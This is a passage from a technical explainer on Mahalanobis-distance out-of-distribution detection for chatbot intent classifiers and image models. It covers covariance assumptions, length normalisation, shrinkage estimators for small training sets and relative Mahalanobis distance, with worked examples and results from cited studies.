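where the r_i are the eigenvalues of Σ_1⁻¹Σ_2. Each r_i is a ratio of the two classes' variances along one direction, so identical matrices give a distance of 0. Estimates from finite samples differ even when the true matrices are equal. Linderman and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 matrices with one true covariance and about as many images per class as in the real data. The real distances were systematically larger than the simulated ones.

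They also found that a class's variance tends to be larger than average along nearly all directions or smaller along nearly all of them. Multiplying a shared covariance matrix by 0.5 or 1.5 is therefore a fair simplification of real features.

The simulation assumes Gaussian data. Extreme values make covariance estimates vary more from sample to sample, so some of the excess distance could come from the shape of the distribution. To avoid this problem, a developer can subtract each utterance's intent mean, randomly reassign the residuals to the intents and recalculate the distances. The shuffled groups keep the extreme values but have no real differences in covariance.

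Müller and Hein calculated a simpler quantity. They rescale the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, pick a random direction and take the squared difference between a class's variance and 1. Averaged over all directions, this is

deviation = [2 trace(A²) + trace(A)²] / [d(d + 2)]

where *d* is the number of features and A = Σ^(−½)(Σ_k − Σ)Σ^(−½). They then average over the classes. If Σ_k is a multiple *c* of Σ, the deviation is (*c* − 1)², so the classes with covariances of 0.5 and 1.5 both give 0.25. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, DeiT3 0.24 and the augreg model 0.05. Sampling error explains almost none of this, since for Gaussian data with *n* examples per class it contributes about 2/*n*, or 0.002 for 1,000 images.

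### Errors in the class means

The third assumption can fail even when the other two hold. The average of *n* requests differs from the true mean by a random error with covariance Σ/*n*. Even if Σ is exact, the squared distance of new requests therefore averages 768 × (1 + 1/*n*) instead of 768, which is 776 with 100 examples and 922 with five. If a developer adds an intent with five examples to a system that has 100 for every other intent, the new intent's requests will score almost four standard deviations too high, and the detector will reject most of them.

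An intent's training mean can also be systematically wrong, because customers may phrase the intent differently from the crowd workers who wrote its training data. To test for this, a developer can measure the squared Mahalanobis distance between the training mean and the mean of the intent's held-out requests. With 100 training and 20 validation utterances per intent, as in CLINC150, random error alone gives an average of about 46. A much larger value means that the training mean does not represent new requests, though the cause could be overfitting by the encoder rather than different phrasing.

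Linderman and colleagues add the random error in each estimated mean to the covariance around it, which divides the distance by about 1 + 1/*n* and brings the 922 back to 768. They also pull each mean towards the overall mean. If the true means vary four times as much as requests do around them, the estimate for an intent with five examples is about 95% its own average and 5% the overall mean. Neither adjustment corrects a mean estimated from unrepresentative requests.

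### Dividing by the length

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before calculating the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. This can make unequal covariances equal. If vectors in one class are 1.73 times as long as those in another but vary equally in direction, their variances are three times as large, as in the example of 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing by the length removes this difference.

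In Müller and Hein's tests, the features followed the Gaussian line more closely after normalisation. The images rejected at the 95% threshold also came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. If every image had the same 5% chance of rejection, about 77 classes would still be expected to have no rejected images, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. The synthetic images no longer caused failures with the three models reported in detail.

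The next table compares the deviation score with the share of OOD images that the detector accepted, averaged over five OOD datasets. Some of the models were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset.

| Image model | Deviation, plain | Deviation, normalised | FPR at 95%, plain | FPR at 95%, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
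| SwinV2-B, with ImageNet-21k | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| EVA02-B, with ImageNet-21k | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, with ImageNet-21k | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 46.3% | 37.5% |

Normalisation reduced the FPR in 41 of 44 models and cut the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. The exceptions were the base and large augreg models, whose feature lengths already varied little, and ResNet50, an older convolutional network. The FPR rose from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large augreg model and from 49.5% to 52.0% for ResNet50. ResNet50's FPR fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on OOD images close to the ImageNet classes, but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on distant ones. Length can therefore carry useful information about far-OOD inputs, which normalisation discards.

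The deviation score predicts detection performance poorly. The two versions of ConvNeXtV2-B have nearly equal deviations but very different error rates, and the augreg2 model has a lower deviation than SwinV2-B but is much worse at detection. A poor fit to the shared covariance is therefore not enough to ruin detection, and detection can fail for other reasons, although reducing the misfit usually helps.

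The augreg and augreg2 models started from the same pretrained network but were fine-tuned differently, including in learning rate and image augmentation. Augreg2 classifies slightly better, but its FPR is more than twice as high. Fine-tuning choices that hardly affect accuracy can therefore affect whether the Gaussian model fits reasonably well.

### Adjusting the length by degrees

Because full normalisation sometimes hurts, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, shorten the vectors by an adjustable amount:

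φ(h) = h / ‖h‖^β

With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of lengths 16 and 25 become 4 and 5, so the second is 25% longer than the first instead of 56%. Negative values of β increase the differences in length. Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2 on image models and found that the best value varied widely with the model and the OOD dataset.

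Janiak and colleagues choose β without OOD examples, using two measurements of the ID features. The first, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many directions the data vary in around a typical point, using its 50 nearest neighbours. If the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the 50th, the data vary in many directions, because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. The second, the spectral slope, measures how fast the variances λ_i fall, as the slope of a straight line fitted to log λ_i against i. If the variances fall evenly by a factor of 1,000 over 768 components, the slope is −0.009.

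Across models, a lower product of the dimensionality and the size of the slope went with better detection by all the Mahalanobis variants. The slope cannot be the direct cause, because invertible linear transformations of the features can give Σ any slope, including zero, without changing the Mahalanobis distance. The slope is useful only as a symptom of how a network arranges its features during training.

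The rule for choosing β is also only loosely connected to that correlation. Janiak and colleagues calculate the product for every β and take the most pronounced turning point within the range. For many models this is a maximum, although lower products predict better detection across models. They acknowledge that the comparison between models need not determine the best β within one model. The case for the rule rests on its results, again for five OOD datasets:

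| Image model | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, with ImageNet-21k | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| EVA02, with ImageNet-21k | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| CLIP, with ImageNet-12k | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| Average of 12 models | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

The chosen β did better than both fixed settings for seven of the twelve models. Its average gain over full normalisation is only 0.7 points, and its main benefit is avoiding most of the loss in performance that full normalisation causes in models that do better without it. According to the conference slides for *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, the rule is limited because it does not find the best β on every dataset and gives each model a single β for all inputs.

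Janiak and colleagues also measured the variance of the logarithm of the ID scores, a single check on the whole model. For Gaussian features with a shared covariance and 768 dimensions, this variance should be about 0.0026. In the example with covariances of 0.5 and 1.5, it is about 0.30, more than a hundred times as large, even though the average distance is the same. They split the variance into a part from the ordinary distance to the mean and a part from the direction of the deviation. The two parts usually partly offset each other, because inputs far from the mean tend to deviate in high-variance directions, where the score gives distance less weight.

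*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* also links feature geometry to detector performance. In its image experiments, measures of neural collapse correlated with the ranking of detectors at 0.37 to 0.70. Measurements on training data can therefore help narrow the choice of detector, but they do not replace a test on realistic unsupported inputs.

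### Separate covariance matrices

The direct repair for unequal covariances is to give each intent its own matrix. In the earlier example, every intent would then average 768 and one threshold would suit them all. But the distance would no longer order points by density, because the constant *C* in the Gaussian formula differs between intents. Minus twice the log density under intent *k* is, up to a constant,

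(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (h − μ_k) + log det Σ_k

Relative to the shared matrix, the determinant term adds 768 × ln 0.5 = −532 for the compact intents and 768 × ln 1.5 = 311 for the spread-out ones. Their average scores change from 384 and 1,152 to 236 and 1,079, which widens the gap from 768 to 843. A developer could use the full density to choose the intent and the distance alone to decide on rejection.

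Separate matrices also need far more data. Linderman and colleagues simulated ten classes in two dimensions with unequal covariances, and separate matrices worked well only when each class had enough points. Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which assumes that the classes' matrices vary around a common one. Its estimate for a class is approximately

w × (the class's own matrix) + (1 − w) × (the shared matrix), with w = n/(n + ν)

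The number ν acts like a count of imaginary examples with the shared covariance. If ν is 300 and a class has 100 real examples, the class's own covariance matrix gets a weight of one quarter. As ν increases from a small value to a very large one, the class matrices go from nearly separate to all equal to the shared matrix. The method fits ν to the training data, so it needs no OOD examples.

Linderman and colleagues also tried two simpler versions. The diagonal version rotates the features so that the shared matrix is diagonal, then estimates only one variance per direction for each class. The coupled version adds a scale factor to each class, to capture how some classes vary more than others overall. The table gives AUROCs on image data. The shared version is almost the same as the relative Mahalanobis distance, so the comparison isolates the effect of relaxing the shared-covariance assumption.

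| ID images | OOD images | Shared | Full matrices | Diagonal | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 89.83% | 90.63% | 89.14% | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.42% | 93.50% | 90.86% | 90.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.17% | 79.22% | 79.22% | 78.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.98% | 81.20% | 82.88% | 79.29% |
| ImageNet | near | 79.28% | 70.66% | 80.60% | 80.98% |
| ImageNet | far | 92.70% | 86.31% | 90.85% | 90.72% |

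The shared covariance is best in three of the six rows. The full matrices help only on CIFAR-10, where each class has about ten training images per feature, and do badly on ImageNet, where each class has fewer than two. Linderman and colleagues blame overfitting and the use of a single strength ν for all directions. The diagonal versions improve near-OOD detection on ImageNet but lose about two points on far-OOD images and four points of classification accuracy.

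These results give little reason to expect gains on intents. CLINC150 has only about one training utterance per intent for every eight features, so fitting a full covariance matrix to each intent would probably overfit badly. Of the versions that can match the observed mix of compact and spread-out classes, the coupled one requires the least, but its only advantage was on near-OOD images from ImageNet.

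### Fine-tuned intent encoders

All of these measurements come from image models, but Podolskiy and colleagues' published figures for fine-tuned RoBERTa allow a rough check on text. On CLINC150, the cosine between an utterance and its intent mean averages 0.96 with a spread of 0.11. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, a spread that large means that most utterances lie very close to the direction of their mean while a few lie far from it.

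A single Gaussian would not produce this pattern. The spread of cosines is widest when each intent varies along only one direction, at right angles to its mean, and even then a Gaussian with an average cosine of 0.96 would have a spread of about 0.06. If the published spread is a standard deviation over utterances, the features have heavy tails, unequal covariances or both. The detector still reached an AUROC of 98.4% on the same dataset, so the misfit did not prevent good detection.

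Normalisation may have less to correct here than in many image models. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's intent means differ in length by only about 1%, which makes it more like the augreg model than SwinV2-B. The feature vectors of individual utterances could still vary in length, and the published figures do not cover them.

The tests need only supported requests. In CLINC150, sampling error alone would give a deviation score of about 0.02, so a score like SwinV2-B's 0.26 would be easy to distinguish from sampling error. Each intent's average distance, like the threshold, is best calculated on validation requests. If the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, these averages would vary by about 9 or 10 points between intents with 20 requests each. A variation of 100 points or more would mean that some intents need a different threshold from others.

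## Estimating the covariance matrix from few examples

Even if fine-tuned features were Gaussian with one shared covariance, the Mahalanobis score would need an accurate estimate of Σ. A 768 × 768 covariance matrix contains 295,296 different variances and covariances, and a new chatbot may have only five or ten examples of each intent. With so little data, the estimated matrix either has no inverse or has one that is badly wrong in some directions.

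### Too few examples to invert the matrix

Each training utterance adds variation to Σ along one direction, the line from its intent's mean to the utterance. Within an intent, the differences from the mean add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and the intent contributes at most one fewer independent direction than it has utterances. With *N* utterances and *K* intents, Σ therefore has non-zero variance in at most *N* − *K* independent directions.

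Five examples for each of the 150 intents in CLINC150 make 750 utterances. They cover at most 600 of the 768 directions, because the limit is the number of utterances minus the number of intents. The estimated variance in the other 168 directions is exactly zero, so the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero. Ten examples per intent raise the limit to 1,350, which is enough for all 768. A chatbot with five intents and 100 examples of each covers at most 495 directions, fewer than CLINC150 with five examples per intent.

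The usual workaround is a pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and gives every zero-variance direction a weight of zero. A request can then lie any distance away along those directions without raising its score. In the earlier example with two intents, if the developer has only the four utterances whose vertical value is 0.1, the vertical variance is 0 and the pseudoinverse is diag(1, 0). Request A still scores 4, but request B, at (0, 0.5), scored 25 with all eight utterances and now scores 0, because the pseudoinverse gives no weight to the vertical direction, in which B differs from the training requests.

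### Invertible but unreliable

Ten examples per intent make Σ invertible, but the inverse is still a poor estimate. *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026), a cosmology paper, distinguishes two effects of inverting an estimated covariance matrix: a bias, which a constant factor can correct, and added noise.

The bias makes distances too large. For Gaussian data, *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* gives the average of the inverted matrix as a multiple of the true inverse. Allowing for the *K* estimated means, the multiple is

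N / (N − K − 768 − 1)

With ten examples per intent in CLINC150, the inflation factor is 1,500/581, or about 2.6, and with the full 100 it is 15,000/14,081, or about 1.07. At ten per intent, the squared distance for new supported requests would average about 1,980 instead of 768, and errors in the intent means would raise this to about 2,180. Multiplying every score by 2.6 doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same, but the threshold must be 2.6 times higher.

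The noise harms the ranking because the errors differ between directions. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, note that the largest estimated variances are systematically too high and the smallest too low. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are ten examples per intent, random-matrix theory predicts estimates from about 0.05 to 2.8. The score would then give some directions about fifty times as much weight as others, although all of them should have equal weight.

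The next table shows the size of both effects for 150 intents under the Gaussian model. The last column is for unsupported requests that have the same covariance as supported ones, but whose mean is shifted far enough that their average score would be three standard deviations above the supported average if Σ were known exactly.

| Examples per intent | Inflation of distances | Standard deviations above supported requests |
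|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 2.9 |

Seven examples per intent are just enough to make the covariance matrix invertible, but the estimate is nearly useless for a request like this. The smallest estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by them makes the score very noisy.

### An experiment that changes only the covariance

Talur et al. (2023) tested how much of the trouble with small training sets comes from estimating Σ. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 60 utterances, five for each of ROSTD's 12 intents, then kept the encoder fixed and estimated the covariance from different numbers of training utterances.

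| Encoder trained on | Covariance from | AUROC | FPR at 95%, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 utterances | 60 utterances | 84.98% | 37.95% |
| 60 utterances | about 30,000 | 98.92% | 4.07% |
| about 30,000 | about 30,000 | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The last row comes from Podolskiy and colleagues. An encoder trained on five examples per intent separated unsupported requests from supported ones almost as well as one trained on the full dataset. Most of the drop in performance came from the covariance estimate.

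The encoder was fine-tuned on the 60 utterances, but nearly all of the 30,000 are new to it. Fine-tuning pulls the features of training utterances towards their means, so a covariance matrix estimated from them is probably too small. Some of the gain could therefore come from using utterances the encoder was not trained on, rather than from using more of them.

Talur and colleagues conclude that a non-invertible matrix contributes to the poor result. But their AUROC rose sharply up to about 400 utterances and only modestly after that, even though a matrix estimated from 400 utterances is still singular and leaves almost half of the directions uncovered. Performance seems to have depended more on sampling the important directions well than on having an invertible matrix.

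### Diagonal and shrinkage estimators

Talur and colleagues tried three replacements for the standard covariance estimate, because a developer with 60 utterances cannot collect 30,000. None of the three needs extra data or a change to the encoder.

- **Diagonal:** keep the variance of each feature and set all covariances to zero. Every feature varies at least a little, so the matrix has an inverse, but the correlations are lost.
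- **Shrinkage:** mix the standard estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction, (1 − α)Σ + α v̄ I, where v̄ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. Talur and colleagues used α = 0.1 throughout.
- **Ledoit–Wolf:** the same mixture, with α calculated from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. The review *Covariance Estimation* (2012) notes that the result is always positive-definite, which means that every direction has a variance above zero.

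Shrinkage keeps the principal directions and changes only the variances, from λ to 0.9λ + 0.1v̄. In the four-utterance example, the variances 1 and 0 become 0.95 and 0.05. B's score rises from 0 to 3.2 and A's from 4 to 4.4, so B counts as unusual again, though less so than it should. With all eight utterances, shrinkage makes the scores worse. The variances 1 and 0.01 become 0.95 and 0.06, and B's score falls from 25 to 4.2, the same as A's.

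The table gives AUROCs averaged over 20 runs, each with a new random training set. Its rows run from the smallest training set to the largest. The energy score is a baseline that depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them, while MSP depends only on the differences.

| Dataset, examples per intent | Utterances | Standard | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf | MSP | Energy |
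|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-COARSE, 5 | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 | 94.93 | 92.96 | 93.43 |
| SNIPS, 5 | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 | 90.23 | 89.27 | 88.92 |
| ROSTD-COARSE, 10 | 30 | 87.23 | 95.99 | 96.48 | 96.45 | 94.58 | 95.35 |
| SNIPS, 10 | 50 | 85.27 | 90.57 | 90.68 | 90.67 | 89.27 | 89.75 |
| ROSTD, 5 | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 | 94.33 | 92.13 | 93.92 |
| ROSTD, 10 | 120 | 94.44 | 96.79 | 97.37 | 97.27 | 95.32 | 96.98 |
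| CLINC150, 5 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 | 94.76 | 94.08 | 94.95 |
| CLINC150, 10 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 95.73 | 96.05 | 96.00 | 95.25 | 95.99 |

The standard estimate does worse than MSP in every row with 120 utterances or fewer, while all three replacements do better than MSP. On ROSTD with five examples, shrinkage achieves about two thirds of the gain from the 30,000-utterance covariance. Its advantage over the energy score is much smaller, at most 1.5 points, and its results on the three smaller datasets vary by 1 to 5 points between runs. Replacing the standard estimate is therefore essential for a small training set, but the evidence for choosing shrinkage over the energy score is modest.

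The ROSTD-COARSE result with 15 utterances shows why such a crude correction works. Fifteen points vary in at most 14 directions, and shrinkage gives each of the other 754 a variance of 0.1v̄. A displacement of a given length then counts roughly 500 times as much outside the 14 directions as it does on average inside them. The score is therefore close to the Euclidean distance from the small subspace that contains the training requests. The pseudoinverse discards the part of the distance that lies outside this subspace.

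Setting α by the Ledoit–Wolf method made no useful difference, changing AUROC by at most 0.1 points from the fixed value. Ledoit–Wolf minimises the error in the covariance matrix, which is dominated by the large variances. The detector uses the inverse, which is dominated by the small ones, so the α that Ledoit–Wolf chooses may not be best for detection.

### Why the gain on CLINC150 is small

On CLINC150, shrinkage adds half a point of AUROC with five examples per intent and nothing with ten. At a threshold that catches 95% of unsupported queries, the five-example detector wrongly rejects 21.9% of supported queries with shrinkage and 23.1% without it. Podolskiy and colleagues reported a rate of 6.8% with the full data, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the encoder and the intent means.

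One reason may be how Talur and colleagues define the standard estimate. Their formula subtracts a single overall mean from every utterance, as the marginal distance does, instead of the mean of its intent. The 750 utterances then cover up to 749 directions instead of 600, leaving only 19 uncovered. The same formula leaves 709 uncovered on ROSTD and 754 on ROSTD-COARSE.

Another reason is that mixing the sample covariance matrix with an equal-variance matrix brings only marginal improvements when there are few dimensions relative to the number of examples or when the true variances differ widely, according to *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013). The variances of trained features usually do differ widely. Ledoit and Wolf's nonlinear shrinkage, which corrects each variance separately, is designed for such cases, but Talur and colleagues did not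 test it.

The Gaussian calculation predicts noticeable noise at ten examples per intent, yet the standard estimate does as well as shrinkage at that size. Perhaps the unsupported queries in CLINC150 are so far away that the noise doesn't matter, or perhaps shrinkage with a fixed α of 0.1 removes too little of it. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Talur and colleagues also varied the number of CLINC150 intents while keeping ten examples of each. Shrinkage was far better than the standard estimate with few intents, and the gap closed as intents were added. Adding intents therefore improves the covariance estimate, but it also makes detection harder because unsupported queries are closer to an intent mean. The distance from an unsupported query to the nearest mean fell by 20% between 3 and 20 intents, and by 37% on average with all 150.

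### Smaller training sets in other experiments

Talur and colleagues took their starting hypothesis from *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which compared detectors for image classifiers on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. With all the training images, the Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and MSP on 14. With 10% of the images, it had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 3 pairs and MSP on 7. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of estimating the covariance.

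That explanation is doubtful for their data. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and their network has at most 512 features, so the formula above gives an inflation of only about 1.12. The classifiers also became much worse, with accuracy falling from 95.75% to 82.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.26% to 37.37% on CIFAR-100. Poor features could explain the decline without any error in estimating Σ. The effect also depended on the OOD images. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the Mahalanobis AUROC on photographs of scenes fell from 86.9% to 50.9%, but on house numbers it fell only from 88.1% to 82.3%, while MSP dropped from 80.7% to 55.8%.

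Tajwar and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no covariance matrix. It averages the squared Euclidean distance from an input to 20 training images of each class and takes the smallest average. It beat the Mahalanobis score on 10 of the 16 pairs with a tenth of the data, but on only 4 with all of it.

For intents, Podolskiy and colleagues plotted detection performance on CLINC150 against the fraction of the training data used. The marginal distance was the most stable. It has an advantage with few examples because it estimates one mean from all the utterances instead of 150 means from a few each. The partial distances were also more stable than the full class-conditional one, which suggests that the noise in the small-variance directions was tolerable at the sizes tested. It is unclear whether they also retrained the encoder on each fraction. If they did, the decline in performance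 would reflect both a worse encoder and a worse estimate of Σ.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, take the opposite approach and remove the small-variance directions. They used image encoders without fine-tuning. They argue that a new dataset occupies only part of such an encoder's feature space, so dividing by near-zero variances amplifies noise. Their method keeps the leading directions that hold 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variances fall slowly, and needs no OOD examples. It beat both the full Mahalanobis and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The largest gains were on OOD images far from ImageNet, where one encoder's AUROC rose from 82.83% to 90.64%.

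This result does not carry over easily to intent classifiers. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the unsupported requests of CLINC150 stand out in the later components, so dropping those components could remove the signal along with the noise. Shrinkage reduces the weight of the smallest-variance directions but keeps them in the score, so it is safer for a fine-tuned encoder with few examples.

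## Relative Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) also leaves some directions out of the score, but it chooses them using the labels instead of the variances. It removes the directions along which all intents have the same mean. Ren and colleagues proposed it for near-OOD inputs after finding that the ordinary score detects far-OOD images well but often fails on images that resemble the training data.

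RMD takes the ordinary score and subtracts the marginal distance, which uses the overall mean μ and the label-free covariance Σ_all:

RMD(h) = min over k of MD_k(h) − marginal MD(h)

The method needs no OOD examples, no retraining and no parameter to tune. Every intent has the same marginal distance subtracted, so the nearest intent stays the same, and the ordinary score splits exactly into two parts:

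MD(h) = marginal MD(h) + RMD(h)

Over the training utterances, the own-class and marginal distances both average 768 in a base-size encoder, so the own-class version of RMD averages 0.

Ren and colleagues interpret RMD as a likelihood ratio. Each distance corresponds to a Gaussian log density, so RMD compares the density of the nearest intent with that of a background Gaussian fitted to all requests. The idea comes from earlier work on generative models, which often give OOD inputs a high density. Dividing by the density under a background model corrected this. Gangal and colleagues' likelihood-ratio detector for intents applies the same principle with two language models instead of Gaussians.

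### The noise that RMD removes

Ren and colleagues investigated the near-OOD failures in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs. They split the Mahalanobis distance into one term per principal component. In the 120 components with the largest variances, the terms were clearly larger on average for OOD images than for ID images. The averages were similar in the remaining components, but these were so numerous that their random variation obscured the difference in the first 120. Subtracting the background distance reduced the later terms to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

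The marginal distance alone reached only 52.88% on this test, so the ordinary score was the sum of a fairly good score and one close to chance.

A partial distance can also remove the later components. AUROC peaked at 79.72% with the 76 leading components and fell as more were added, but choosing that number requires OOD examples. Leaving out the leading components made detection worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite for house numbers, which are far-OOD, so the useful directions depend on the OOD data.

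Ren and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simple simulation with two classes drawn from Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions. The class means were −1 and +1 in the first dimension and 0 in all others, and the standard deviation was 0.25 in every dimension. The OOD points had means of −3 and +3 in the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The ordinary score reached an AUROC of only 83.13%, while RMD reached 100%.

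The Gaussian formulas explain both numbers. ID points have an average distance of 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. The eight standard deviations add 64 to the OOD average, which is small relative to that variation. After the subtraction, only the first dimension contributes, and the average is about 0 for ID points and 56 for OOD points.

The simulation favours RMD because the OOD points differ from the classes in the one dimension that separates the classes. If the same eight-standard-deviation shift were in the second dimension, the ordinary score would still reach about 83%, but RMD would be close to 50%.

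### What the subtraction discards

The simulation is a special case of a general result. Yang and colleagues give its starting point, which is that the total covariance is the sum of a within-class and a between-class part:

Σ_all = Σ + Σ_b, with Σ_b = π_1 m_1 m_1ᵀ + … + π_K m_K m_Kᵀ

Here m_k = μ_k − μ is the position of the mean of intent *k* relative to the overall mean, and π_k is that intent's share of the training data. The rank of Σ_b is at most *K* − 1, because the m_k, weighted by π_k, sum to zero.

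The rest is algebra. Let M be the matrix with columns √π_k m_k, so that Σ_b = MMᵀ. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix plus a low-rank term, gives

Σ_all⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹M (I + MᵀΣ⁻¹M)⁻¹ MᵀΣ⁻¹

Write x = h − μ and substitute this into the marginal distance. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both distances and cancels, which leaves

RMD_k(h) = m_kᵀΣ⁻¹m_k − 2m_kᵀΣ⁻¹x + tᵀ(I + MᵀΣ⁻¹M)⁻¹t, with t = MᵀΣ⁻¹x

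This formula depends on the request's feature vector x only through the numbers m_kᵀΣ⁻¹x, one per intent. Their weighted sum is zero, so *K* − 1 of them determine the last. Linear discriminant analysis uses these same coordinates to separate classes. With the 150 intents of CLINC150, RMD depends on 149 dimensions of the 768-dimensional feature space and is unaffected by the other 619.

The formula is easier to read after a change of coordinates. Linderman and colleagues point out that rescaling and rotating the features in this way does not change RMD. Choose coordinates in which the within-class covariance is the identity and the between-class covariance is diagonal, with variances b_i. Then

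RMD_k(h) = sum over i of [(x_i − m_ki)² − x_i²/(1 + b_i)]

If the intents have the same mean along direction i, both b_i and m_ki are 0, and the two terms cancel exactly. If their means are far apart along that direction, b_i is large and almost nothing is subtracted. For intermediate values of b_i, the subtraction reduces the direction's contribution without removing it.

In the example with two intents, the vertical feature has the same mean for both, so it drops out of the relative distance. The table adds a third request, C, at (8, 0), well beyond the "balance" mean at (4, 0).

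| Request | MD | Marginal distance | RMD | MSP score for OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the "transfer" mean, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0003 |
| A, at (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B, at (0, 0.5) | 25 | 25.8 | −0.8 | 0.0003 |
| C, at (8, 0) | 16 | 7.2 | 8.8 | below 0.0001 |

B has the same RMD as a request at the "transfer" mean, so no threshold can reject one and accept the other. RMD and MSP lead to the same decision about B because neither depends on the vertical feature. More generally, if a softmax layer has the weights Σ⁻¹μ_k from the Gaussian model, two requests with identical probabilities for every intent also have identical RMDs. The classification layer of a fine-tuned encoder may not have exactly these weights, so in practice the two scores can depend on slightly different directions.

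RMD improves on MSP for requests like C. The softmax layer is almost certain that C belongs to "balance", because the probability it assigns to "balance" only rises as a request moves away from "transfer". But RMD starts to rise again once the request has passed the "balance" mean.

The subtraction therefore makes some unsupported requests easier to detect and others harder. If the Gaussian model holds for CLINC150 and the intents lie far apart, the standard deviation for supported requests is about 39 for the ordinary score and about 17 for RMD, because a sum of 149 squared terms varies less than a sum of 768. An unsupported request with 50 extra points in the 149 coordinates stands out by 1.3 standard deviations under the ordinary score and by 2.9 under RMD. If the 50 extra points are in the other 619 directions, it still stands out by 1.3 under the ordinary score but not at all under RMD.

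Corrections for small training sets can undo the cancellation. If a developer shrinks Σ and Σ_all separately, each towards its own average variance, their difference no longer has low rank. With 10% shrinkage in the two-intent example, B's RMD rises from −0.8 to 2.4, while the "transfer" mean stays at about −0.8. This may be an improvement, but Ren and colleagues tested a different score. Adding the same constant to the variances in both matrices keeps the cancellation exact.

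### BERT on CLINC150

Ren and colleagues tested a standard BERT on the 150 intents of CLINC150, both before fine-tuning and after three epochs of it. The fine-tuned model labelled 96.53% of supported requests correctly. The out-of-distribution detection results are AUROCs.

| Encoder | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75.48% | 91.98% | not applicable |
| Fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

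For the unmodified encoder, RMD cuts the share of misordered pairs from 24.5% to 8.0%. Such an encoder's features vary for many reasons besides the user's intent, such as length and phrasing, and most of this variation is noise for a detector of unknown intents. RMD uses the labels to find the 149 coordinates in which intents differ, so it provides part of the benefit of fine-tuning with only two covariance matrices. Even MSP on the fine-tuned encoder is still five points better than RMD on the unmodified one.

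After fine-tuning, the ordinary score is 0.3 points ahead of RMD. Ren and colleagues give no spread between runs, so this lead could be due to chance, but RMD clearly has no advantage here. They suggest that fine-tuning deletes the disruptive features, or that most of the remaining features come to distinguish ID from OOD inputs. The second explanation fits a result from Podolskiy and colleagues, who found that the marginal distance, which RMD subtracts, detects unsupported requests about as well as the full score on a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Together, the two experiments suggest that the unsupported requests in CLINC150 differ from the supported ones both inside and outside the 149 coordinates, so discarding either part does little harm to detection.

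With unmodified encoders, RMD may help only in detecting changes of meaning. The ordinary Mahalanobis score on Uppaal and colleagues' unmodified RoBERTa features separated newsgroup posts from other kinds of text almost perfectly. With the 20 newsgroups as classes, RMD would keep only 19 of the 768 coordinates, and the features that distinguish text from another source could lie mostly in the other 749.

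RMD also beat the ordinary score in all six comparisons on image models without fine-tuning, for instance by 79.91% to 67.19% with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning, the same transformer reached 94.42% with the ordinary score and 93.09% with RMD. For BiT, another model, RMD stayed ahead after fine-tuning, but the paper reports the same two figures for its CIFAR-100 test before and after fine-tuning, so one pair may be a copying error.

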